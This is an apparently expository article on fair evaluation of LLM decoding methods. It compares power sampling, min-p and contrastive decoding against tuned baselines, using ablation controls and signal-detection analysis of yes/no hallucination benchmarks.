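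Power sampling beat low temperature on all five models, so a real improvement seems to remain on this test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, low temperature was ahead by 0.1 to 0.7 points on four of the five models. On HumanEval, power sampling's gain over low temperature for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct was 2.7 points, compared with 14.7 in the original paper. Zhou and colleagues used α = 5 and a temperature of 0.2 on HumanEval, which may account for some of the change. They were also promoting a rival method, so power sampling was now a baseline and might not have been tuned as well as possible.

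The rerun also shows why copying baseline scores is risky. Plain sampling on Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.9% in the rerun and 49.8% in the original paper, nominally with the same model, decoder and questions. The low-temperature scores were much closer, at 62.3% and 62.8%. Guo and colleagues took their baseline accuracies from earlier papers instead of rerunning them. They compare their method's 75.8% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with baselines that include the original paper's 69.0% for low temperature. If that temperature was a poor choice in 2025, every later paper that copies the score uses the same poorly tuned baseline.

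#### The reply that power sampling is a different thing

Defenders of power sampling can answer that no temperature setting reproduces its effect. Low temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, while power sampling sharpens the distribution over complete texts. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two resulting distributions can be almost completely different even for texts of two tokens.

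In their construction, the first token is either a or b. The model chooses b R times as often as a. After a there is only one possible ending, while after b there are N equally likely ones. The probability of starting with a is then

low temperature: 1 / (1 + R^α)

power sampling: 1 / (1 + R^α / N^(α−1))

Take R = 3, N = 10 and α = 4. Under plain sampling, the model starts with *a* 25% of the time and with *b* 75% of the time. Low temperature sharpens that split, so the model starts with *a* only 1.2% of the time. Power sampling instead sharpens the probabilities of complete texts. The single text that starts with *a* has a probability of 25%, while each of the ten that start with *b* has 7.5%, so the model starts with *a* 92.5% of the time. Suitable values of R and N can make the low-temperature and power distributions as different as one likes.

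The proof shows that the methods differ, but not which one gives better answers. If a is the start of a sound proof and b leads to ten different muddled arguments, power sampling is right far more often. If b leads to ten wordings of the same correct answer, power sampling is right 7.5% of the time and low temperature 98.8%. The difference can also be modest. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), texts that start with the less certain token get 21.3% of the probability under power sampling and 30.8% under low temperature. The mathematics is therefore a good reason to test power sampling against low temperature, and the gain that matters is the one measured in that test.

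#### Models that gain little from a lower temperature

Base models typically gain a lot from a lower temperature alone. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that lowering it from 1 to 0.25 raised MATH500 accuracy by 19.9 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13.0 on Qwen3-8B-Base. The gain was only 0.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and zero on deepseek-math-7b-rl, which had been through reinforcement learning. A likely explanation is that such training has already concentrated the probabilities, so lowering the temperature has little further effect.

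*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on newer models. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B scored 83.9% with standard decoding, 84.6% at a lower temperature and 82.2% with power sampling. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the same model scored 48.1%, 48.4% and 53.5% respectively, so the lower temperature tested doesn't explain the gain from power sampling there. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, power sampling scored below standard decoding on most of the tests. This paper also promotes a competitor to power sampling, so the same caution about tuning applies.

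An evaluator can't know in advance which kind of model they have, but they can find out with a temperature sweep on a small set of questions, which takes little compute.

### Min-p and the size of the search

The gain from power sampling was large, but a setting that requires no extra compute explained most of it. The dispute over min-p is whether any general gain remains once competing samplers get the same amount of tuning.

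Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define min-p as a truncation rule with one number, p_base. The sampler keeps a token v only if

p(v) ≥ p_base × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the top token. It then rescales the surviving probabilities and draws from them. This is a plausibility constraint used as a sampler by itself.

In one example from the min-p paper, a model at temperature 3 completes a sentence about what a rainbow refracts. It assigns 34.4% to "light", 8.1% to "sunlight" and 3.4% to "water". With p_base at 0.1, min-p's cut-off is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain, and "light" rises to 80.9%. Top-p keeps many more candidates, so "light" rises only to 38.2%.

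The advantage should therefore appear mainly at high temperatures, and in their results it does. These are GSM8K scores for Mistral 7B:

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% | −0.9 |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% | +3.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% | +17.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% | +6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

At temperature 1.5, min-p scores 17.7 points higher than the baseline. But someone who wants correct answers would use temperature 0.7, where the difference between the two is within the stated standard error of 1 to 1.5 points.

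The same ten scores also show what an unequal search would do. Sort a method's M measured scores from lowest to highest as s_1 to s_M. If an evaluator tries n of the settings at random and keeps the best, the expected result is

Σ s_i × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n), summed from i = n to M

where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from M. Applied to the five temperatures in the table, this gives:

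| Temperatures tried | Top-p, expected best | Min-p, expected best | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 18.1% | +5.2 |
| 2 | 22.9% | 27.6% | +4.8 |
| 3 | 30.0% | 32.2% | +2.2 |
| 4 | 34.4% | 34.3% | −0.1 |
| 5 | 36.1% | 35.2% | −0.9 |

Min-p is the more forgiving of the two. It loses less at a bad temperature, which is a real benefit to people who don't tune, but its best score is no higher. An evaluator who tried all five temperatures for min-p and only two for top-p would expect to find a gain of 12.3 points. (The averages depend on which temperatures are in the list, and few people would try 3 on arithmetic problems.)

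#### The larger sweep

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, did this on a much larger scale. They ran nine models, each in base and instruction-tuned form, on GSM8K with four samplers: temperature alone, top-k, top-p and min-p. They tested 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six values of each truncation rule's parameter, which gives 186 settings for each truncation rule and 31 for temperature alone. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

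*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* compared the samplers after trying the same number of settings for each. It averaged scores over the three seeds, drew N settings at random for each sampler and kept the best score. It repeated the draw 150 times and averaged the results, for every N from 1 to 100. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference on 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three.

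A second analysis subtracted the best score of any other sampler from min-p's best. This is slightly unfair to min-p, because its three competitors get N tries each, or up to 3N in total. The first analysis doesn't have this flaw and supports much the same conclusion. It is also consistent with La Rosa's finding that truncation adds little at common temperatures on many newer models. Neither analysis tests the claim that min-p makes creative writing more varied, because both use GSM8K, which only measures whether answers are correct.

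Nguyen and colleagues used a judge model to score creative writing. From the results in Nguyen's public code repository, Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had been tried with about twice as many settings as top-p and about ten times as many as temperature alone. The published table also gave the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01 rather than 50.14) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07 rather than 50.43). This made the published difference 1.94 points, compared with 1.58 if the higher score is used for both methods and 0.07 if the lower is used for both. Nearly the whole gain therefore depends on one setting of min-p, and the choice of top-p score matters less.

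#### The human ratings

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories for quality and diversity, and reported that min-p scored higher than top-p "across all settings". They had pooled all the ratings into one test, including those from a low-diversity condition in which top-p ran at p = 0.1, which leaves only one token at most steps where the model is even slightly confident. This badly tuned baseline pulled top-p's average down. They had also collected ratings for temperature-only sampling, a third of the total, but left them out of the paper.

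Schaeffer and colleagues went back to the high-diversity condition and ran 12 tests, one for each combination of two qualities, three temperatures and two competing samplers. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 at the 5% level. Running 12 tests makes a false positive more likely, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The only result that remained significant was min-p's higher quality than temperature-only sampling at temperature 3.

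This undermines the word "consistently" in the original claim, but it doesn't show that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons. The comparisons share participants and texts, so they are far from independent, but a small advantage for min-p fits the data about as well as no advantage does.

#### How the min-p authors responded

Most of the min-p authors' replies are known through their critics, Schaeffer and colleagues. By that account, the min-p authors confirmed that they had left out the temperature-only ratings, and they added them to the final version of the paper. They also called the low-diversity settings "quite experimental" and withdrew their figures for how many software projects used min-p.

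The min-p authors also objected that the GSM8K sweep had used a prompt format meant for Llama models on every model. The critics had copied the command from the min-p authors' notebook. They reran the sweep with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now scored higher on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

The min-p team then ran a new human study that used a complete story instead of three short paragraphs and raised top-p's strictest setting from 0.1 to 0.9. Schaeffer and colleagues interpreted these results as unfavourable to min-p too. Min-p beat the other methods in some conditions, such as temperature 2 with high diversity, but its ratings for both quality and diversity were higher at temperature 1.

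In their revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users pick a temperature and keep it. They also state that min-p and top-p perform about equally between temperatures 0 and 0.5. Their argument is sound for users committed to a high temperature, and the GSM8K scores support min-p for them. But most users of open models are free to lower the temperature, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

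### A procedure for equal tuning

1. List the settings of both sides and their ranges before running anything. For a sampling baseline, the list should include temperatures from 0 to at least 1, so that the sweep covers greedy decoding and plain sampling, and a few values of top-p.
2. Give both sides the same number of trials. If one side has more settings to adjust, draw 20 random combinations for each instead of running a full grid. Variants of the method that its developers tried and dropped along the way count as trials too. If the method costs far more per trial, the evaluator should report that cost separately rather than give the baseline fewer tries.
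3. Choose the best setting for each side on questions outside the test. The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, which leaves 4,500 that are not in MATH500, and earlier years of AIME can serve for later ones. A tuning set of 200 questions won't separate two settings whose true accuracies differ by one point, but picking the wrong one then costs only that point.
4. Run the chosen settings on the test questions, and don't return to the tuning afterwards.
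5. Publish the score at every temperature for both sides, and the expected best score for each number of trials. Readers can then look up the temperature they use and see how much of the gain depends on searching.

If a paper didn't tune its baseline as hard as its method, readers can often make a roughly fair comparison by using each method's highest score across the reported temperatures. On GPQA with Mistral 7B, min-p is 19.9 points ahead of top-p at temperature 2, but their best scores, both at temperature 0.7, are 29.2% for min-p and 29.0% for top-p.

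## Testing which part of a method produces the gain

A method that combines several changes can beat a well-tuned baseline for reasons unrelated to the proposed explanation. Contrastive decoding for image models is the best example so far. It combines a subtraction meant to remove invented objects with a plausibility constraint meant only to keep the subtraction from doing damage. With sampling, the constraint raises scores even without the subtraction.

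### Two runs and a subtraction

For every new token, contrastive decoding does the following:

1. Run the model on the image, the prompt and the text so far, and record the original logits.
2. Run the same model again with something weakened, and record the second set of logits.
3. Combine the two for each token v: z_cd(v) = (1 + α) · z_original(v) − α · z_weakened(v).
4. Delete every token that fails the plausibility constraint.
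5. Apply softmax to the rest and let the decoder pick.

The number α sets the strength of the contrast and is usually 1. The formula is the same as z_original + α · (z_original − z_weakened), so a token gains when the weakened run scores it lower than the original run does. "Rug" should lose support in the weakened run, where the model can hardly see the rug, while a guess based on habit should keep its support. The subtraction should therefore favor "rug" over the guess.

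Three image methods weaken the second run in different ways:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), from Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, adds random noise to the image. In one of their examples, noise makes a model less likely to call a black banana black and more inclined towards yellow or green.
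- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), leaves the image alone and adds a misleading instruction, for example that the model is a confused object detector.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID), from Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, changes neither input. After the first few layers of the network, it keeps only the pieces of the image that receive the least attention, typically 10% of them. This makes the second run cheaper: one POPE test took 668 seconds with SID, 904 with VCD and 494 with normal decoding.

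The next table returns to the caption "A dog lying on the", with invented logits for the weakened run and α = 1.

| Next token | Original logit | Weakened logit | Contrastive logit | Plain sampling | Subtraction only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rug | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 53.2% | 74.7% | 54.7% | 79.6% |
| sofa | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 32.3% | 12.4% | 33.1% | 13.2% |
| floor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 11.9% | 6.8% | 12.2% | 7.2% |
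| surfboard | −1.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 2.6% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |

The subtraction makes "sofa" much less likely, as intended. But the weakened run happened to give the absurd word "surfboard" an even lower score than the original run did, so the subtraction more than doubles that word's probability.

The factor 1 + α also sharpens the distribution. If the weakened run gave every token the same score, it would contribute no information, but with α = 1 the original logits would still double, which is equivalent to sampling at temperature 0.5. Part of a gain over plain sampling could therefore come from the lower temperature rather than from the weakened run.

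### What the constraint does to a yes/no question

The plausibility constraint applies the min-p rule to the original run, keeping only tokens with at least β times the top token's probability. Leng and colleagues set β to 0.1. In the caption example, the cut-off is a tenth of 53.2%, or 5.3%, so the constraint removes "surfboard".

On a yes/no question, let q be the probability of the less likely answer, and ignore all other tokens. The constraint deletes that answer when q < β(1 − q), which means

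q < β / (1 + β)

With β = 0.1, the threshold is 9.1%. In the earlier cell-phone question, "Yes" had 8.8%, so the constraint removes it and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Leng and colleagues noted that the constraint often leaves a single token when the model is confident, but they presented this as a safeguard rather than a source of the gain.

The threshold rises to 16.7% at β = 0.2 and 33.3% at β = 0.5. At β = 1, only the top answer remains, unless there is a tie. The usual setting makes sampling greedy only on questions where the model gives its top answer at least 91% probability. For a calibrated model, greedy decoding's advantage over sampling is largest when that probability is 75%, where the usual setting has no effect. The constraint should therefore recover some of the advantage but not all.

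### Keeping only the constraint

Yin and colleagues tested this by sampling with the constraint but without the second run or the subtraction. They used POPE questions about images from GQA, a visual question-answering dataset, because the models' answers on these were fairly balanced between "Yes" and "No". The table gives accuracy for two of their three models. The greedy scores come from a separate experiment in the same paper.

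| Model and POPE setting | Plain sampling | Constraint only | VCD | ICD | SID | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 89.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 80.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, random | 84.6 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 89.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, popular | 80.6 | 81.8 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
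| LLaVA-1.5-13B, adversarial | 78.2 | 79.5 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 78.7 | 82.2 |

Across all three models, the constraint alone added 1.2 to 1.6 points. (Yin and colleagues report an improvement of about 2.5% in their text, which doesn't match their table.) ICD scored below the constraint alone in all nine comparisons, and SID scored below it in seven and tied in one. For those two methods, the second run and the subtraction mostly lowered accuracy on this test.

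VCD, by contrast, beat the constraint alone in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain. That holds for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the popular setting (1.3 of 1.4 points) but not for the 13B model on the same setting (1.2 of 2.3). The constraint accounts for an even smaller share on COCO photographs, where it added 1.8 of VCD's 4.2 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random setting. Much of the rest probably comes from VCD making the model answer "Yes" more often on images where it does so too rarely.

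The greedy column also shows that the constraint doesn't turn sampling into greedy decoding over a whole test. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random setting, adding the constraint to sampling recovered 1.6 of the 5.6 points between sampling and greedy decoding.

The constraint did better on Yin and colleagues' other tests. The MME scores now include the benchmark's separate reasoning part. NoCaps tests captions of unfamiliar objects, and LLaVA-Bench is a set of 60 open questions about 24 images. Lower scores are better in the two CHAIR columns.

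| Decoder | MME perception | MME reasoning | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | NoCaps | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1282.1 | 286.7 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| Constraint only | 1392.4 | 302.6 | 22.4 | 7.4 | 83.1 | 65.3 |
| VCD | 1361.7 | 278.6 | 25.8 | 8.3 | 80.9 | 64.2 |
| SID | 1364.6 | 284.1 | 25.2 | 7.9 | 81.2 | 64.5 |
| Greedy | 1475.1 | 349.6 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 83.8 | 65.7 |

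The constraint alone beat both full methods in every column, and greedy decoding beat the constraint alone. On CHAIR, both full methods produced more invented objects than plain sampling, even though they included the constraint, so the subtraction must have made the results worse there.

### Taking the constraint away

The opposite experiment keeps the subtraction and sets β to 0. Huo and colleagues had already run it in 2024, to argue that VCD and ICD add too much noise. These are their accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE with COCO photographs:

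| Decoder | Random, with constraint | Random, without | Adversarial, with constraint | Adversarial, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 87.7 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
| ICD | 86.9 | 82.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 |
| SID | 88.8 | 87.2 | 82.6 | 82.2 |

Plain sampling scored 84.9 on the random setting and 78.7 on the adversarial one. Without the constraint, VCD and ICD scored lower than plain sampling, while SID still scored 2.3 and 3.5 points higher.

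VCD's subtraction seems to help when combined with the constraint, perhaps because the constraint removes tokens that the subtraction wrongly promotes, as with "surfboard". On the random setting, the subtraction alone lost 1.6 points, and the constraint alone gained 1.8 in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. If these effects added up, VCD would gain about 0.2 points, but it gained 2.8 in one paper and 4.2 in the other. The size of the interaction is uncertain because the two papers' sampling baselines differ by 1.3 points. Measuring it properly requires testing neither part, each part alone, and both in the same set-up.

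Leng and colleagues varied β for VCD on MME's perception questions, which are also yes/no:

| β | VCD's score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1299.0 |
| 0.01 | 1324.4 |
| 0.1 | 1340.9 |
| 0.2 | 1343.1 |
| 0.5 | 1474.0 |

Plain sampling scored 1279.2. VCD without the constraint scored only 20 points higher, and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of nearly 40. At β = 0.5, where the constraint deletes any answer with a probability below 33.3%, VCD scored almost exactly the 1475.1 that Yin and colleagues measured for greedy decoding alone. Leng and colleagues took the rising scores as evidence that the constraint matters for reducing hallucination. A simpler explanation is that a stricter constraint brings the decoder closer to greedy decoding.

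Better evidence for SID comes from Huo and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, where it raised accuracy on the adversarial POPE setting from 79.3% to 83.3%. But Yin and colleagues found that SID lowered greedy accuracy from 83.6% to 82.3%, nominally with the same model and the same kind of questions. Most of the disagreement comes from the greedy baselines, which differ by 4.3 points, while the SID scores differ by only one. Until someone explains the difference in baselines, SID's gain over greedy decoding on this test remains doubtful.

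### Captions

Generating a caption takes many steps, and the constraint can delete unlikely tokens at each one. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the constraint-only test to long captions and two newer models.

They first checked how closely constrained sampling resembles greedy decoding, using the Jaccard index: the number of distinct tokens that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. These are the averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the LLaVA-Bench questions:

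| β | Similarity to greedy decoding | Similarity to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.339 | 0.279 |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.314 |
| 0.4 | 0.455 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.583 | 0.342 |
| 1.0 | 0.968 | 0.351 |

The other two models followed the same pattern but reached similarities of only 0.779 and 0.733 at β = 1. Bendre and colleagues attribute the shortfall to near-ties between tokens, where one different choice changes the rest of the answer. They also stress that at β = 0.1 the output is already closer to greedy decoding than to plain sampling. That is weak evidence, because the output is also closer to greedy decoding at β = 0, where there is no constraint. At the usual setting, only about a tenth of the total rise in similarity has occurred.

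The caption scores are more convincing. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image, measured on 500 COCO images. The sampled rows use temperature 1, and the rows with the constraint use β = 0.1.

| Decoder | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
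| Constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best on all three models, and this also held for the per-object version of CHAIR. On the two newer models, adding only the constraint to plain sampling produced more than 90% of the improvement that greedy decoding did. VCD and SID include the same constraint but produced a much smaller improvement, so their subtraction undid most of its benefit. Raising β to 0.2 helped both methods, but neither matched greedy decoding.

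The exception is LLaVA-1.5-7B, where SID beat the constraint alone by 1.6 points per caption and 1.3 per object. SID may also improve captions with greedy decoding. Huo and colleagues found that it cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with invented objects from 49.6% to 44.2%, but Yin and colleagues found a rise from 21.6% to 24.9%. Yin and colleagues' much lower rates suggest shorter captions, which could explain some of the disagreement. Bendre and colleagues tested SID's captions only with sampling, so their results don't resolve the disagreement.

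### Random noise in place of the subtraction

If the subtraction works because it contains information about the image, replacing it with random numbers should remove the benefit. Bendre and colleagues recorded the adjustments z_original − z_weakened during captioning with LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then added random numbers with the same mean and spread to the original logits instead, keeping the constraint on. They averaged three runs for each version.

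| Version | Captions with an invented object | Invented objects among all mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 57.2% | 17.4% |
| Noise matched to VCD | 51.4% | 14.1% |
| SID | 51.8% | 15.0% |
| Noise matched to SID | 51.5% | 15.0% |

Noise did better than VCD's real adjustments, which is strong evidence against VCD's explanation, at least for captions from this model. Noise did about as well as SID's adjustments, but that result is harder to interpret. Noise with the constraint also beat the constraint alone (53.4%) by about 2 points, although random numbers have no obvious way of making a caption more accurate. Chance or some difference in set-up can apparently produce a gap of that size, and SID's 1.6-point advantage over the constraint alone is no larger, so it may have the same cause.

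Bendre and colleagues also counted how often each method raised or lowered the scores of tokens naming real and invented objects, among the ten highest-scoring tokens at each step. Only SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B clearly did what the theory predicts, raising 58.7% of the real objects and lowering 61.2% of the invented ones. From this and the noise test, they conclude that the adjustment carries no signal specific to hallucination.

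That conclusion goes too far for SID. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the comparison that matters is whether real objects gain more than invented ones. Their average adjustments show that they do:

| Model | SID's average adjustment, real objects | Invented objects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +0.505 | −0.193 | +0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.565 | +0.225 | +0.340 |
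| InternVL3-8B | +1.084 | +0.428 | +0.656 |

For VCD and ICD, the difference was below 0.1 in either direction on every model. These averages pool tokens from many steps, and real and invented objects weren't always candidates at the same step. A cleaner test would compare them only at steps where both were candidates.

### Measuring the subtraction by itself

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *CONCOR* and also repeated the on/off experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B with VCD, ICD, SID and AvisC, whose second run keeps only the parts of the image that attract unusually high attention. Turning the constraint on improved all four methods on both POPE and AMBER, a test of free descriptions. The AMBER runs also used top-p and top-k throughout, so some truncation remained even with the constraint off.

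CONCOR's main test has 2,000 COCO images, each with a five-option question about which object is visible. One option is right. The four wrong ones include an object that often appears alongside something in the image and one that would be out of place in the scene. Chen and colleagues read the logits from both runs before any constraint applies and compute the contrastive grounding margin:

margin = (z_original − z_weakened for the right option) − (the average of the same difference over the wrong options)

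A positive margin means the subtraction raises the right option relative to the wrong ones. In the caption example, the difference is +1.0 for "rug", −0.3 for "sofa" and +1.5 for "surfboard". The margin of "rug" is therefore +1.3 against "sofa" and −0.5 against "surfboard". Multiplying the margin by α gives the change in the right option's lead.

These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 71.1% without any method:

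| Method | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.029 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | +0.393 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | +1.279 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | +3.254 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD's subtraction shifted scores in the wrong direction on most questions, which agrees with the noise test. The other three methods mostly shifted them in the right direction. SID made large corrections but also large mistakes, and tripling α made it worse. SID and AvisC kept positive average margins on all four models tested, but ICD did not. On the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, ICD's margin was positive on only 5.6% of these questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

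So contrastive decoding sometimes helps the right answer, but a positive margin doesn't prove that the second run added anything useful. Suppose the weakened run gave all five options the same score. The margin would then equal the right option's original lead over the average wrong one, so it would be positive wherever the model already had that lead. The subtraction would only lower the effective temperature. All the accuracies above come from sampling at temperature 1, where such sharpening helps, and raising α to 3 sharpens further. Greedy decoding on the same questions would show how many of the corrections came from more than sharpening.

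A good margin also doesn't guarantee good captions. On AMBER, 48.0% of AvisC's descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% for the baseline and 39.0% for SID. Chen and colleagues attribute part of AvisC's problem to the text it writes earlier in the description. In a separate experiment, they had the ordinary decoder continue 120 opening passages, each in a plain version and a version with extra adjectives but no extra objects. The adjectives raised the share of continuations with an invented object from 20.0% to 31.7%, largely because the model then mentioned more objects.

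### Controls to run

For a method like contrastive decoding, all of these runs should use the same model, prompts, images and length limit:

1. **Remove the part.** Keep the subtraction and set β to 0. If the gain vanishes, the method needs the constraint, though the subtraction may still contribute when the constraint is on.
2. **Keep only the part.** Sample with the constraint and no second run. If this matches the full method, users can save the cost of that run.
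3. **Replace the part with noise.** Keep the constraint and swap the real adjustments for random ones of the same mean and spread. A stricter version uses the adjustments computed for a different image, which also preserves any general preference for particular words. The full method should clearly beat both.
4. **Match the sharpening.** Sample the original logits at temperature 1/(1 + α), with the same constraint. For α = 1, that is temperature 0.5.
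5. **Repeat the comparison with greedy decoding.** The constraint cannot change plain greedy decoding, because the top token always survives. It can still change greedy contrastive decoding by blocking a token that the subtraction has moved to the top, so the evaluator should run that version with and without it.

Other methods need their own controls in place of noise. For activation steering, the control can be a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. With best-of-N, the evaluator can pick one of the N answers at random instead of using the scoring model. For methods that revise a draft, the model can write the second draft after seeing criticism of a different answer.

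## Separating better discrimination from a shift in the answer prior

A greedy baseline removes any gain that comes only from less random sampling, but it can still be weak on a yes/no test because the model may favour one answer. On a balanced test such as POPE, a model that says "Yes" only 39% of the time misses at least 22% of the objects that are there. Making it say "Yes" more often can therefore raise its accuracy without making it any better at telling present objects from absent ones.

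Yin and colleagues compared greedy decoding with greedy visual contrastive decoding (VCD) on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On POPE's random setting with COCO photographs, greedy decoding produced "Yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised this rate to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial setting with GQA images, greedy decoding already produced "Yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this rate to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

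VCD shifts answers towards "Yes" because its weakened run favours "No". Noise hides objects, so the weakened run by itself produced "Yes" on only 28.2% of the COCO questions. Subtracting its scores therefore lowers "No" relative to "Yes".

### Two sham methods

Yin and colleagues built two methods that only push the model towards "Yes", to see how much that push achieves. One adds an instruction to the prompt to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" differ by less than a set amount. This only lowers the model's threshold for answering "Yes". If the set amount is 0.2, for example, the threshold falls from 50% to 40%.

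On the COCO random setting, the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy to 87.6% and the forced "Yes" to 89.6%, a percentage point above VCD. On the 13B version, both beat VCD (90.2% and 90.0% against 89.2%). On the GQA adversarial questions, where the model already leaned towards "Yes", the forced "Yes" cut the 7B model's accuracy from 80.9% to 76.4%.

These results show that a threshold shift is enough to produce gains of this size. They don't prove that VCD only shifts the threshold, since two methods can reach similar accuracy in different ways. We need to see the model's hits and false alarms separately to distinguish a threshold shift from better discrimination.

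### Recovering discrimination from accuracy and the yes rate

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of "Yes" questions that the model answers "Yes", and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of "No" questions that it answers "Yes". On a test with equal numbers of both:

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

yes rate = (TPR + FPR) / 2

Adding the two equations, or subtracting one from the other, gives

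TPR = accuracy + yes rate − 0.5

FPR = yes rate − accuracy + 0.5

For greedy decoding on the COCO questions, accuracy is 0.871 and the yes rate is 0.392, so TPR is 0.871 + 0.392 − 0.5 = 0.763 and FPR is 0.392 − 0.871 + 0.5 = 0.021. Readers can do the same calculation for any paper that reports accuracy and yes rate on a balanced test. Li and colleagues reported both when they introduced POPE.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination. It assumes that each question supplies some amount of evidence for "Yes" and that the model says "Yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines the sensitivity d′ as the distance between the evidence for the two kinds of question, in units of its spread, and the criterion c as the threshold's position relative to their midpoint:

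d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. On COCO, d′ is 0.72 + 2.03 = 2.75 for greedy decoding and 1.04 + 1.42 = 2.46 for VCD. The criterion falls from 0.66 with greedy decoding to 0.19 with VCD, which means the model answers "Yes" much more readily.

| Questions and decoder | Accuracy | Yes rate | TPR | FPR | d′ |
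|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 |
| COCO random, SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% | 2.55 |
| COCO random, "say Yes" prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 |
| COCO random, forced "Yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 |
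| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 |
| GQA adversarial, forced "Yes" | 76.4% | 65.9% | 92.3% | 39.5% | 1.69 |

VCD and SID raised accuracy on COCO but lowered discrimination. SID can be compared directly with the forced "Yes" because their false-positive rates are almost identical. The forced "Yes" finds 83.8% of the objects that are present, while SID finds 80.3%. Moving greedy decoding's threshold therefore works better than SID here, and it doesn't require a second run of the model.

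#### How far to trust d′

Rounding matters little. It can shift each recovered rate by up to 0.1 points, so greedy decoding's d′ on COCO lies between about 2.73 and 2.77.

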